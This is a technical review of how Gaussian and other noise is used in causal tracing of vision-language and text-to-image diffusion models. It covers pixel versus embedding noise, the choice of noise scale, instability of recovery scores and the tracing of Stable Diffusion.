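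Replacing an image with noise is a different intervention from adding noise to it. *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (2026) describes replacing the image with noise that keeps each colour channel's mean and standard deviation but removes recognisable objects. The noise enters the model as "pixel_values", the usual software name for the preprocessed image. The description is fairly detailed but leaves the units unclear, because the mean and standard deviation come from the "original pixel values", which could mean the values before or after normalisation.

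The number of noise draws matters most for results on individual images. Kumar S and colleagues traced LLaVA-1.5 ten times with DDPM corruption, the kind of noise used to train diffusion models. The highest score among the top-ranked tokens averaged 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.37 between runs. With blur, which involves no random draw, the average was 0.64 and the standard deviation 0.003. Averaging over 500 photographs, as Li and colleagues did, should smooth out much of this variation in the overall map, but a heatmap from one photograph and one draw could be misleading.

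A missing noise scale matters because visible noise can have little effect on the model. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Gaussian noise lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in images, from 58.18 to 56.53, and its score on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, from 28.7 to 28.6. A recovery score divides by the drop that the noise causes, and damage this mild would make that drop very small. Li and colleagues describe the drops in their trace as measurable, but do not give the average probability of "yes" in the clean or corrupted run.

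### Other traces with damaged pixels

Li and colleagues present their study as the first to use controlled Gaussian noise on input images for causal tracing in large vision-language models. The claim appears to hold for noise on pixels, but not for noise on image representations. Palit and colleagues had already corrupted BLIP's output patch embeddings. Basu and colleagues had also added noise to LLaVA's visual tokens and question words, but even restoring ten layers together did not recover the answer. The 2023 thesis only proposed a trace, and Bhutani and colleagues mention no pixel-noise trace before Li's in their review of earlier work.

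It is unclear why one noise trace of LLaVA failed and another succeeded. Li and colleagues left the question intact, so the model had less corruption to recover from. Their noise may also have left much of each picture visible. Noise on visual tokens has remained in use. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes adding it at three standard deviations to every visual token as it enters the language model, which is enough to reduce accuracy to chance.

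Kumar S and colleagues traced CLIP's image encoder and compared each token's recovery score with its patch's overlap with the object. The correlation over 100 examples was only 0.062, and they concluded that influential tokens often lie outside the object. Their measure of overlap weakens this conclusion. It divides the area shared by the patch and the box around the object by the total area they cover, so a patch entirely inside a box with the area of 20 patches has an overlap of only 0.05. One of their main examples of a poorly placed token has an overlap of 0.049, so it could be well inside the object. Other highly ranked tokens had no overlap at all, which is better evidence for their conclusion.

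Restoring parts of the encoder can also give misleading results. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that restoring the MLP output in an encoder's last block seemed to repair almost all the damage from a corrupted image. But that output made up most of the length of the block's output vector, so restoring it meant restoring nearly the whole vector. The same could happen in Li's trace wherever an MLP output is large compared with the rest of the hidden state.

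Bhutani and colleagues also cleaned the noisy photographs with Restormer, a network that removes noise without access to the original, and copied states from the cleaned version, instead of the original clean image, into the noisy run. Among the LLaVA errors that a clean image could repair, these states corrected 39% at layer 8 and none at layer 12. The loss of effect near layer 10 therefore does not depend on copying perfectly clean states.

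Salazar and colleagues found a more serious problem with corrupted images. Qwen3-VL-4B normally relied on the image to identify an object, and used the information in the states of the question's words only when the image contained none. When they replaced the whole image with random pixels, drawn from a uniform distribution instead of a Gaussian one, and restored the words' clean states at every layer, the model identified the object in 81.9% of natural photographs. But when they gave it an intact image of one object and copied in word states from a run on another, it named the second object in only 3.3% of natural pairs.

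They cite Li's work when they warn that corrupted images may bring out mechanisms a model does not normally use. Their own test was more extreme because it removed the whole image and restored the words at all layers at once. How far the warning applies to Li's trace depends on how much of the cow was still visible through the noise.

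## What the image encoder does to the noise

Li and colleagues added noise to pixels, while Palit and colleagues added it to the image encoder's output patch embeddings. Pixel noise passes through every layer of the encoder before it reaches the text side of the model. The encoder may average out most of the noise, amplify it, or map the noisy image to vectors similar to those of a different, ordinary image. Noise added to the output patch embeddings skips the encoder and reaches the text side exactly as sampled.

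### Averaging within a patch

The encoder begins by computing weighted sums of the pixels in each patch. Suppose one colour channel of a 16 by 16 patch has values between 0 and 1, and each of its 256 pixels receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors mostly cancel in the mean brightness, which shifts with a standard deviation of only 0.1/√256 = 0.00625. If the patch shows sky with a brightness of 0.70, the noisy mean will lie between 0.69 and 0.71 in about nine draws out of ten.

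The noise affects fine texture much more than the patch mean. The difference between two neighbouring pixels contains only two errors, so its noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14, which is about 23 times the shift in the mean. If the hairs of a cow's coat make neighbouring pixels differ by 0.05, the noise in each difference is nearly three times as large as the difference. An edge between a dark half and a light half of the patch survives easily, because averaging over the 128 pixels in each half reduces the noise in the contrast between them to 0.0125.

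All three cases follow from one formula. A linear filter multiplies each pixel by a weight w_i and adds up the results. Independent noise with standard deviation σ changes the filter's output by a random amount with

standard deviation = σ · √(Σ w_i²) = σ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the filter's norm. The mean has 256 weights of 1/256 and a norm of 1/16, while the difference between two pixels has weights of 1 and −1 and a norm of √2. Filters with the same norm receive the same amount of noise, whatever pattern they respond to. They differ in how much signal they collect. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so a filter that adds them up collects more signal than one that subtracts them.

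In BLIP's encoder, each coordinate of an input patch embedding is the output of one such filter, which has 768 weights across the three colour channels. The formula still applies as long as σ is measured on the pixels the filter receives, after resizing and normalisation.

### Attention, normalisation and the MLPs

With fixed attention weights, attention is also a weighted sum, but over patches instead of pixels. If the noise is independent across patches, attending equally to all 576 reduces its standard deviation to 1/24 of the original, while attending to a single patch leaves it unchanged.

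But the noise also changes the attention weights, because the encoder computes them from noisy vectors. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so an error of +1 in a patch's score multiplies its weight by about 2.7 before the weights are rescaled, and an error of −1 multiplies it by about 0.37. The effects of these errors don't cancel, and strong noise can shift attention towards patches that scored highly by chance. Averaging also becomes less effective in later layers, because the patches' errors are no longer independent once attention has mixed the patches.

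Before each attention and MLP step, a normalisation layer rescales every vector to a standard size. If the noise in a vector is as long as the signal and at right angles to it, the combined vector is √2 times as long as the signal alone, so rescaling leaves the signal at 71% of the size it would have without noise. If the noise is three times as long, the signal falls to 32%. Normalisation therefore keeps the inputs to each step at an ordinary size, but less of each input carries information about the picture. In BLIP, noise added after the encoder is not rescaled by these layers and can make the vectors several times their usual length.

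The MLPs can turn random noise into a consistent shift. For example, if a unit passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, Gaussian noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ gives it an average output of about 0.4σ. Vision Transformers use a smoother version of this function, which has a similar effect. Pixel noise that averages to zero can therefore move the embeddings of many noisy images in the same direction.

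### How pixel noise moves CLIP's embeddings

Measurements on CLIP fit this account. In *Mint*, Bao, Deng and He (2025) tested three versions of CLIP's image encoder on images with 15 types of corruption, including Gaussian noise, at five levels of severity. They measured the variance of image embeddings around their class average, and the variance of the class averages around the overall average. Both shrank as severity increased, for every type of corruption. For example, the embeddings of noisy horse images moved closer to each other and to those of noisy truck images.

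Independent noise added to the embeddings would scatter them. Bao and colleagues scaled every embedding to length 1, so for classes of equal size, the total variance is 1 minus the squared length of the average embedding. A smaller variance therefore means that the average is longer and the embeddings point in more similar directions.

Bao and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of CLIP's final normalisation step. They divide the vector before normalisation into four parts, whose squared lengths can be written as m for class information, i for other image content, s²h for a shift common to all corrupted images, and s²r for random noise. Here s is the severity of the corruption. Their result is

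variance between classes = m / (m + i + s²h + s²r)

variance within classes = (i + s²r) / (m + i + s²h + s²r)

With m = 20 and i = 80, the clean variances are 0.20 between classes and 0.80 within them. Adding a common shift of 60 and random noise of 40 reduces them to 0.10 and 0.60. Both variances also fall in the measurements. If all 100 units were random noise, the variance between classes would still fall to 0.10, but the variance within them would rise to 0.90. The model therefore needs a common shift to reproduce the measured fall within classes. It leaves out attention and the MLPs, so it does not show where in the encoder the shift arises.

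Accuracy under the benchmark's strongest Gaussian noise shows how much class information remains usable. The last column shows accuracy after correction with Mint, Bao and colleagues' method.

| Encoder and test | Guessing | CLIP, all 15 corruptions | CLIP, Gaussian noise | With Mint, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-10-C | 10% | 59.0% | 35.5% | 59.0% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100-C | 1% | 35.8% | 19.7% | 29.4% |
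| ViT-L/14, ImageNet-C | 0.1% | 39.6% | 27.4% | 33.0% |

Gaussian noise lowered accuracy more than the average corruption did, but accuracy stayed well above chance. Mint recovered part of the loss by adjusting the weights of the encoder's normalisation layers and the text embeddings used for comparison, so the noisy images must still have contained class information that the unmodified model could not use. A corrupted run with pixel noise may likewise leave much of the information about the object in the model, but weakened.

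The results on the two CIFAR tests probably overstate the effect of noise added at the encoder's resolution. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, and enlarging them to CLIP's 224 pixels spreads each noisy pixel over a block about 7 pixels wide. A 16-pixel patch then covers only about five original pixels, so the noise cancels far less when averaged over the patch. Noise of 0.1 shifts the patch mean by roughly 0.04, compared with 0.00625 when the noise is added at 224 pixels.

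According to *SwordBench* (2026), Gaussian noise visibly lowers CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C only at severity 3 and above, and the drop is largest at severity 5. The benchmark excludes severity 5 from its later tests because the damage often obscures the object.

CLIP also tolerates the loss of fine detail, as expected if it relies mainly on larger patterns. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) describes shrinking images and then enlarging them to CLIP's 336-pixel input size. Shrinking the images more moved their embeddings further from the originals, but the two remained substantially correlated. The embeddings of human and AI-generated paintings stayed largely separate even when the images had been shrunk to 112 pixels. Noise is a harder test, however, because it adds false detail as well as hiding real detail.

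These CLIP studies measured one embedding per image. LLaVA's language model receives a vector for every patch, and these vectors could move more or less than the single embedding. Bao and colleagues also scaled their embeddings to length 1, which removes any change in length. To compare pixel noise with embedding noise in a particular model, an experimenter would need to run the encoder on clean and noisy versions of the same images and measure how much each output vector changes in direction and length.

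### Vectors that no image would yield

Pixel noise and embedding noise differ most clearly in models that turn images into a fixed vocabulary of visual tokens. Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied such models in *Where Hallucinations Live*. The encoders in these models replace each patch's vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook. Pixel noise may change which entry the encoder selects, but it always selects a valid one. In Chameleon, one of these models, the language model then looks up an embedding for that entry, as it does for a word. Noise added after the lookup produces a vector that matches no entry's embedding, so the language model would never receive it from an image.

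Hegde and colleagues added enough Gaussian noise at this later point to lower the average cosine similarity between clean and noisy embeddings to about 0.5. With independent noise, that means the noise is about 1.7 times as long as the embedding. In all their test records for Chameleon and for VILA-U, another codebook model, the noisy embedding was closer to the codebook entry of another record than to its own, but it still wasn't a normal input.

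LLaVA has no codebook, but a similar problem arises at the input patch embeddings. Each patch in LLaVA-1.5 has 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 pixel values, which the encoder maps linearly to a vector with 1,024 coordinates. Pixel changes can move this vector in at most 588 independent directions. Independent noise on the vector spreads evenly over all 1,024, so at least 43% of its variance falls in directions that no pixel change could produce. This counting argument does not apply to BLIP's Base encoder, which maps 768 pixel values to 768 coordinates, but a noisy vector there may still correspond only to impossible pixel values, such as negative brightness.

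Corrupting an image before the encoder can also have different effects from corrupting its embeddings afterward. Hegde and colleagues measured the distance between clean and corrupted hidden states in the language model, relative to the length of the clean ones. Gaussian embedding noise produced an early peak of 0.93 in VILA-U and 0.64 in Chameleon. Blurring the image before encoding produced an early peak in Chameleon but not in VILA-U, whose encoder is less sensitive to blur. Hegde and colleagues tested blur on only these two models and did not repeat the comparison with pixel noise, but the blur result shows how much an encoder can suppress damage to the pixels.

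The size of a change to the embeddings is also a poor predictor of its effect. Hegde and colleagues shuffled the visual tokens' embeddings between positions, which leaves each individual vector natural. This was the largest change they tested, but the language model's states barely diverged.

Averaging over many images can help distinguish pixel noise from noise added directly to the embeddings. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) reports that corrupted retinal photographs clustered separately from clean ones in the embeddings of a LLaVA-1.6 model. It measures the shift as the distance between the average clean embedding and the average corrupted embedding. Independent, zero-mean noise added directly to the embeddings would leave this distance near zero over a large set of images, however strong the noise was. A large distance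 indicates a common shift, which an encoder can produce from noisy pixels.

Pixels that show no picture are not a neutral input to the language model either. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* also reports a version of the random-pixel test on Qwen3-VL-4B with plain black or plain white images. When the clean states of the question's words were restored, the model identified the object in 91.7% of natural photographs with either colour, compared with 81.9% with random pixels. Perhaps the encoder's output for random pixels interferes more with the restored states. For questions about location or relations between objects, results for the three types of image were within about one percentage point of each other.

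### Corrupting the whole image or only the object

Noise on the object alone leaves clues to its identity in the surroundings, which whole-image noise also damages. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) measured how much these clues matter by asking six vision-language models to name the object in a specified region of a photograph. In some versions of each photograph, they replaced the object with a generated one of the same type, or with a different object that suited the scene to varying degrees. They then added Gaussian pixel noise to the object's region, the surroundings or the whole image, at levels of 0.5 and 1.0.

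Without noise, the models correctly named about 80% of original and same-type objects, about 50% of different objects closely related to the scene, and about 40% of less related ones. With noise of 0.5 on either the object or the whole image, accuracy fell to 50% for original and same-type objects and to nearly zero for the others. The noise had apparently hidden most of the information about the object. The models probably inferred the remaining correct answers from the scene, since a laptop is a good guess for an obscured object on an office desk. Whole-image noise at this level left enough of the scene intact for such guesses, which fits the averaging example, where broad patterns survive noise that hides fine detail.

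Noise on the surroundings alone often improved accuracy. Merlo and colleagues found the clearest improvement for objects that did not suit the scene, where accuracy rose steadily as the noise increased. In a causal trace, such an improvement could make the correct answer more probable in the corrupted run than in the clean run. The denominator of the recovery score would then be negative, and the score would no longer measure recovery.

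Adding noise to a region can have different effects before and after the encoder. The encoder's self-attention may copy information about a cow into the vectors for the grass and fence around it. If an experimenter then adds noise only to the cow's output patch embeddings, this information remains in the other vectors, and the model may still answer "brown". Noise on the cow's pixels damages the information before the encoder can spread it. But attention also spreads the effects of the noise, so the vectors for the grass can change even though its pixels are intact.

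Restoration has the same problem. When noise corrupts the cow's pixels, restoring a clean grass vector may bring back information about the cow, so a positive recovery score at that position does not prove that the model used the grass. A clean cow vector can likewise contain information about the meadow. Li and colleagues cite attention-knockout experiments, which block selected attention connections, as evidence that models draw object information from the object's own tokens in middle to late layers. This suggests that those tokens remain important, but not that they hold all the information.

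An experimenter could estimate the spread by comparing two corrupted runs, one with noise on the object's pixels and one with noise on its output patch embeddings. If "brown" becomes much less likely only in the pixel run, the remaining embeddings probably preserve the colour. The noise in the embedding run must be strong enough to make the object's embeddings unusable, or the difference could come from weaker corruption.

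### Matching the injection point to the component

To find out where the encoder combines an animal's outline with its colour, an experimenter has to corrupt the image before that happens. If the noise is added to the pixels, restoring a single patch after each encoder layer in turn can show how the importance of that position changes. In BLIP, restoring a state in the encoder also improves the image vectors available to all twelve layers of the question encoder. This avoids a problem in Palit's trace, where later layers could draw on the corrupted image again after each restoration.

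The language model receives the same vectors whether the noisy pixels pass through the encoder during the trace or the experimenter computes the vectors beforehand and inserts them. A trace like Li's, which restored states only in the language model, would therefore give the same scores either way.

| Injection point | What the noise destroys | What stays natural | What a trace can test |
|---|---|---|---|
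| Pixels, whole image | Fine texture first, then larger shapes as the noise grows | The encoder's processing of a real but noisy image | Image encoder, projector and text layers |
| Pixels, object only | The object's detail, but not clues from the scene | The surrounding pixels, though not necessarily their output vectors | The same components, with the scene still visible |
| Input patch embeddings | Coarse and fine patterns, without averaging over pixels | The original pixels and the question | Image encoder, projector and text layers |
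| Output patch embeddings, all patches | Information throughout the encoded image | All states inside the encoder | Projector and text layers |
| Output patch embeddings, object only | Information at the object's positions, but not copies elsewhere | The encoder's states and the other patches' vectors | Projector and text layers |
| Projected visual tokens | Image information at the language model's input | The encoder's states, the projector's clean output and the words | Language model only |

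## Choosing how much noise to add

If the noise is too weak, the model still gives the right answer and restoration has almost nothing to recover. If it is too strong, restoring one activation may not help because everything around it is too damaged. Researchers have used several rules to choose a scale between these extremes, which can lead to very different amounts of damage. The choice also affects how reliable the recovery scores are.

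### Rules for setting the scale

The most widely copied rule sets the noise to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. Meng and colleagues found that noise at one standard deviation lowered the probability of the correct answer so little that the effects of individual states were hard to see. They needed a larger drop, but they give no reason for choosing three instead of two or four. For two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, they set the noise to 0.025 and 0.03 to match the size of those models' embeddings.

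Later studies of text models kept the factor of three, including *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* and *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a paper on how language models evaluate sources. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) also used it in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, where they traced facts in models that send each token through a few of many small networks, called experts.

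"Three standard deviations" can still mean different amounts of noise, depending on how the standard deviation is measured. Meng and colleagues measured it over the tokens in a body of text, so common words counted more. Lu and colleagues measured it over the embedding matrix, where every word in the vocabulary counts once. An image encoder has no vocabulary, so an experimenter has to measure it over a sample of images. Readers can also mistake the noise's standard deviation for its variance, because Meng and colleagues write the noise as N(0; ν), where ν is the standard deviation, but many authors put the variance in that position. If the embeddings had a standard deviation of 0.04, ν would be three times that, or 0.12. A reader who took this for the variance would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.35, nearly nine times that of the embeddings.

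Another approach is to use the weakest damage that reliably changes the model's answers, which keeps the inputs as close to ordinary ones as possible. Bhutani and colleagues tried severity levels 5 to 8 of each type of image damage on 200 questions. They chose the lowest level that reduced accuracy by at least 15 percentage points, or the strongest level if none did. They then checked the drop on the full dataset with a lenient test. A combination of model, benchmark and damage type passed if its drop plus 1.645 standard errors reached 15 points, so a drop of 12 points with a standard error of 2 would pass. Of the 57 combinations, 47 passed.

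Mild damage leaves fewer answers to trace, because Bhutani and colleagues could trace only those that became wrong. Their set from the MMBench benchmark has 149 images, so a net drop of 15 percentage points corresponds to only about 22 images.

Hegde and colleagues chose the noise scale using only the embeddings. The typical length of the visual embeddings differed more than tenfold between their models, so no single standard deviation would have suited them all. For each model, they tried a range of scales and chose the one that came closest to their target cosine similarity of 0.5. This changes the direction of the embeddings by a similar amount in every model, but the loss of accuracy can still differ.

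For pixels, image benchmarks provide ready-made severity levels. These make an experiment easy to repeat, but level 5 on Bhutani's scale of eight need not match level 5 on the five-level scale of ImageNet-C. Diffusion models provide another scale, because their training mixes images with noise according to a fixed schedule. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, write the image at step t as

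x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where x_0 is the original image, ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α_t falls towards 0 as t increases. The formula shrinks the image as well as adding noise. If the pixel values have a typical size of 1, α_t = 0.1 makes the noise three times as strong as what remains of the image, the same ratio as in Meng's rule. A step number alone does not specify the damage, because α_t depends on the schedule.

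Like Li and colleagues, Basu and colleagues give no scale for their noise in their 2024 work on LLaVA. They refer to the standard causal tracing procedure when describing the noise trace that recovered no states, which suggests three standard deviations but does not confirm it. The 2023 diffusion study's description of its method specifies Gaussian noise on words in the caption but also gives no standard deviation.

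### What three standard deviations does to a vector

Suppose an embedding has d coordinates, with a mean of roughly 0 and a standard deviation of σ. Its squared length is about dσ². Independent noise with a standard deviation of kσ has a squared length of about k²dσ². In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to any given vector, so the squared lengths add:

length of noisy vector / length of original ≈ √(1 + k²)

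cosine between noisy vector and original ≈ 1/√(1 + k²)

| Noise, in standard deviations (k) | Length relative to original | Cosine with original | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 11° |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 1.73 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 60° |
| 3 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 72° |
| 5 | 5.10 | 0.20 | 79° |

When the noise has the usual three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, the noisy vector is about 3.2 times as long as the original and has a cosine of about 0.32 with it. Only a tenth of the noisy vector's squared length comes from the original. In a vector of 768 coordinates, the cosine varies by about 0.03 between draws, so nearly all noisy vectors are close to these values.

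The first row of the table comes from *NoisyCoconut* (2026), which adds noise to a language model's hidden states to make it produce varied lines of reasoning. Accuracy stayed fairly stable under weak noise, then fell steeply as the noise grew and levelled off near random guessing. The method uses noise vectors 0.2 times as long as the hidden state, which kept accuracy within 2–5% of normal. Causal tracing has the opposite aim, so it needs noise strong enough to change the answer.

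Even when the noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings (3σ), a program that knew all the original embeddings could usually identify the token from its noisy embedding. Two unrelated embeddings with 768 coordinates are about 39σ apart, because √(2 × 768) is about 39. A noisy copy of the first would be closer to the second only if the noise moved it more than 19.6σ in that direction. This is about 6.5 times the noise's standard deviation, so it almost never happens. Related words are easier to confuse because their embeddings are more similar. But since the program could usually identify the token, GPT's failure must come at least partly from how it processes such unusual vectors.

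The calculation assumes that all coordinates have a similar size, so a single noise scale is unsuitable when a few are very large. Suppose 765 of the 768 coordinates have a typical size of 1, and the other three have a size of 50. Those three raise the typical size across the whole vector to about 3.3, so the usual rule adds noise of about 9.8 to every coordinate. This is nearly ten times the size of the 765 ordinary coordinates, and their part of the vector has a cosine of only 0.10 with the original, compared with 0.98 for the three large coordinates. The cosine for the whole vector is 0.32, which does not show this difference.

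Very long vectors cause a similar problem. If one patch's vector is ten times as long as the others, adding noise three times as long as a typical vector still leaves it with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, so it may still carry information about the image. Bhutani and colleagues mention unusually long vectors as a possible reason why a few image tokens seem to matter most. Scaling the noise to each vector's length, as *NoisyCoconut* does, would corrupt long and short vectors equally, but it would not help with large coordinates inside a vector.

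The direction of the noise may also matter. Meng and colleagues tried covariance-matched noise, which was stronger in the directions in which embeddings vary most. It did enough damage for a trace, while their ordinary noise with the same total variance, at one standard deviation, was too weak. The covariance-matched noise also had the embeddings' mean, so the extra damage could have come from either the directions or this constant shift.

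### The BLIP sweep

Palit and colleagues chose their noise scale, ν, by testing values from 0.1 to 30 on 200 samples, with ten runs for each, and averaging the recovery scores over all layers and tokens. Because ν is the spread of a multiplier, its values do not correspond directly to the additive noise in the table above. Average recovery fell as ν increased and barely changed at the largest values, but was negative at a few values. They chose 5 to avoid noise so weak that patching would be trivial or so strong that restoration would be impossible.

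Palit and colleagues write that "the role of the noise factor ν is unclear". They leave open why parts of BLIP differ in their sensitivity to noise and why performance does not fall steadily as ν increases.

If one random number multiplied the whole image, that could plausibly explain the flattening at high values of ν. The number would be negative in 16% of draws at ν = 1, 42% at ν = 5 and 49% at ν = 30, so the share of reversed images would hardly change beyond ν = 5. By then, attention would often be concentrated on very few patches, and normalisation would limit the effect of lengthening the vectors further.

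An average over all sites is a poor guide to the best noise scale, because a trace is meant to find differences between sites. If twelve layers average 0.08, one layer could score 0.96 and the others 0, or all twelve could score 0.08, in which case the trace would not locate anything.

Palit and colleagues state, without measuring it, that recovery would be 1 at ν = 0. Under their formula it is undefined, because the clean, corrupted and restored probabilities are all equal and the score is therefore 0/0.

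As the noise becomes weaker, each site's score generally approaches its own limit, which depends on how much of the damage reaches the answer by routes that bypass the site. This limit need not be 1. If slight noise lowers the probability from 0.800 to 0.799, restoring a site that plays no part in the answer leaves the probability at 0.799, for a score of 0. Weak noise therefore doesn't make patching trivial, but it does make the scores hard to measure.

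### Why recovery scores become unstable

Suppose weak noise lowers the probability of "brown" from 0.80 to 0.75, and restoring one activation raises it to 0.78. The recovery score is 0.03/0.05, or 0.60, which is high for a change of only 0.03. A small drop also makes the score more sensitive to errors. An error of 0.01 in the restored probability changes the score by 0.20 if the drop is 0.05, but by only 0.014 if the drop is 0.70.

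A negative score can mean either that restoration hurt the correct answer or that it helped. If noise lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.80 to 0.75 and restoration lowers it further to 0.72, the score is −0.60. The score is also −0.60 if noise raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.75 and restoration raises it further to 0.78. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the three probabilities themselves.

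Very strong corruption makes harmful components harder to find. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda studied attention heads in GPT-2 small known to work against the correct answer. When replacing a word had lowered the average probability of that answer to 0.03, restoring a head could lower it by at most another 0.03. One harmful head had an effect of −0.022, too small to meet their detection threshold. Gaussian noise left the average probability at 0.13, so restoring such a head could lower it further. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the difference between the logits (the model's raw scores) for the correct answer and a particular wrong one, because this difference can keep falling when the probability is near 0.

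Random draws add further variation. In Kumar S and colleagues' LLaVA trace with diffusion noise, the highest scores have a standard error of about 0.12 even when averaged over ten runs. The correlation they report between a token's influence and its overlap with the object also varied more with noise than with blur. For LLaVA, it was 0.051 with a standard deviation of 0.033 under diffusion noise, and 0.046 with a standard deviation of 0.0001 under blur. Using the same noise draw for the corrupted run and its restored runs removes one source of variation. Otherwise, part of the apparent recovery comes from the difference between two draws.

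The method of averaging can change the sign of the result. The near-clean draw in the BLIP example scored −2. If an ordinary draw lowers the probability by 0.70 and scores 0.50, the average of the two scores is −0.75. The ratio of averages, which sums the numerators and denominators before dividing, gives (0.35 − 0.02)/(0.70 + 0.01), or 0.46. This method gives more weight to draws that did more damage, so one nearly harmless draw cannot dominate the result. But it can hide differences between images, because those with large drops contribute most.

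*Trust, but Don't Verify* uses another method to limit the extreme scores that occur when denominators are close to zero. It averages over ten noise draws, then replaces scores below the 5th percentile or above the 95th with the values at those percentiles. This reduces the influence of a few bad scores without discarding the cases, but a small drop is still uninformative.

Lu and colleagues instead excluded facts for which noise caused only a small drop in the difference between the logits of the correct answer and a chosen wrong one. They kept a fact only if this difference was at least 1.0 in the clean run and noise reduced it by at least 0.5. To collect 256 usable facts, they had to scan 390 for Qwen3 and 581 for Mixtral. Because they drew noise once per fact and used that draw for both selection and the trace, their sample favours facts for which the draw happened to be damaging. Halving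 both thresholds gave similar results.

### Whether layer rankings depend on the scale

If a trace shows where a model processes an answer, moderate changes in the noise scale ν should not change which layers rank highest. The BLIP sweep cannot test this, because it averages over layers. Its separate curves for different parts of BLIP are a reason for caution, because if two parts differ in sensitivity to noise, a comparison between them depends on ν.

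The best evidence from image models comes from Bhutani and colleagues, who measured the depth at which restoring all the image tokens lost half its effect. Across 42 combinations of model, benchmark and damage, they found no relation between this depth and the drop in accuracy, after allowing for differences between models. But they chose the damage to keep most drops near 15 points, so the result does not extend to much stronger noise. They also mixed noise with blur and low light, and depth at half effect is a coarser measure than a ranking of individual layers. No study in this literature seems to have compared layer rankings at several noise scales on the same images.

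When Meng and colleagues checked their language-model results with uniform noise, the noise was also weaker. It ranged from −3σ to 3σ, so its standard deviation was only 1.73σ. The shape of the distribution matters little in a vector with many coordinates, because each later computation adds up many independent values. The check therefore mainly compared noise at 1.73σ with noise at 3σ, so the robustness they reported extends to noise a little over half as strong. By coincidence, 1.73σ corresponds to the cosine of 0.5 that Hegde and colleagues aimed for.

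Lu and colleagues varied the scale more directly, restoring the contribution of one expert in layer 44 of Qwen3 at four noise scales on the same 128 facts. They had already identified this expert as important. The last column shows the average recovery divided by the average drop.

| Noise, in standard deviations | Average drop in logit difference | Average recovery | Recovery / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
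| 1 | 1.259 | 0.098 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 4.909 | 0.406 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 5.697 | 0.459 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 6.004 | 0.478 | 0.080 |

The drop nearly quadrupled between one and two standard deviations but increased by only about 5% between three and four, so a small change in scale around three matters little, at least in this model. Recovery rose almost in proportion to the drop, so the expert restored about 8% of the lost logit difference at every scale. The estimate at one standard deviation is much less certain, because the confidence interval for recovery runs from 0.040 to 0.165.

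Despite this stability, the ranking could change with scale. Lu and colleagues kept the layer and expert fixed, so their table would not show whether another expert overtook this one at a different scale. Checking this would require repeating the search through all the layers and experts at each scale. An image study could do the same for every layer and group of tokens, multiplying one noise pattern per image by different amounts so that only the strength of the noise changes.

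## Noise in causal tracing of text-to-image diffusion models

A text-to-image diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts every image from Gaussian noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by a caption. When Basu and colleagues traced Stable Diffusion in 2023, they separately used Gaussian noise to corrupt the caption. They added this noise to the embeddings of a few words, such as "Van Gogh" in "a house in the style of Van Gogh", rather than directly to the image.

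Adding the noise to the starting image would not have removed the style. Stable Diffusion works on a latent, a compressed version of the image, and each number in the starting latent is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 produces another set of normally distributed numbers, with a standard deviation of √(1 + 9), or about 3.16. Rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, these numbers are a different starting point, from which the model would generate a different house, still in the style of Van Gogh.

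### One layer at every step

The 2023 study used Stable Diffusion v1.4, which has two main parts. A caption encoder from CLIP turns the words into vectors, and at each step a network called a UNet predicts the noise to remove from the latent. By the study's count, the UNet has 70 layers: 16 self-attention, 16 cross-attention, 16 feedforward and 22 residual (ResNet). Only the cross-attention layers read the caption.

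The clean run generates a picture from the intact caption, and the corrupted run generates one from the noisy caption. In the restored run, the experimenter replaces one UNet layer's output for the whole picture with the activations from the clean run, at every denoising step. A restored run in GPT replaced only one vector at one token.

The sampling procedure also amplifies the repair. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the caption and one without it, and combines them:

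combined = captioned + α · (captioned − uncaptioned)

If restoring a layer shifts the captioned prediction by δ and leaves the uncaptioned prediction unchanged, it shifts the combined prediction by (1 + α)δ.

Basu and colleagues used templates to write 168 captions about objects, 560 about artistic style, 560 about colour and 56 about actions. They left out viewpoint and counting because Stable Diffusion often got these wrong even with an intact caption. Tracing all 70 layers for all 1,344 captions would take about 94,000 restored images.

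### Scoring a picture

A picture has no correct answer whose probability can be measured, so the researchers used CLIPScore, the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and the caption. They defined a layer's effect as the absolute difference between the CLIPScores of the restored and corrupted pictures. In practice, they used only the restored picture's score, because the corrupted picture's score is the same for every layer tested on a given caption.

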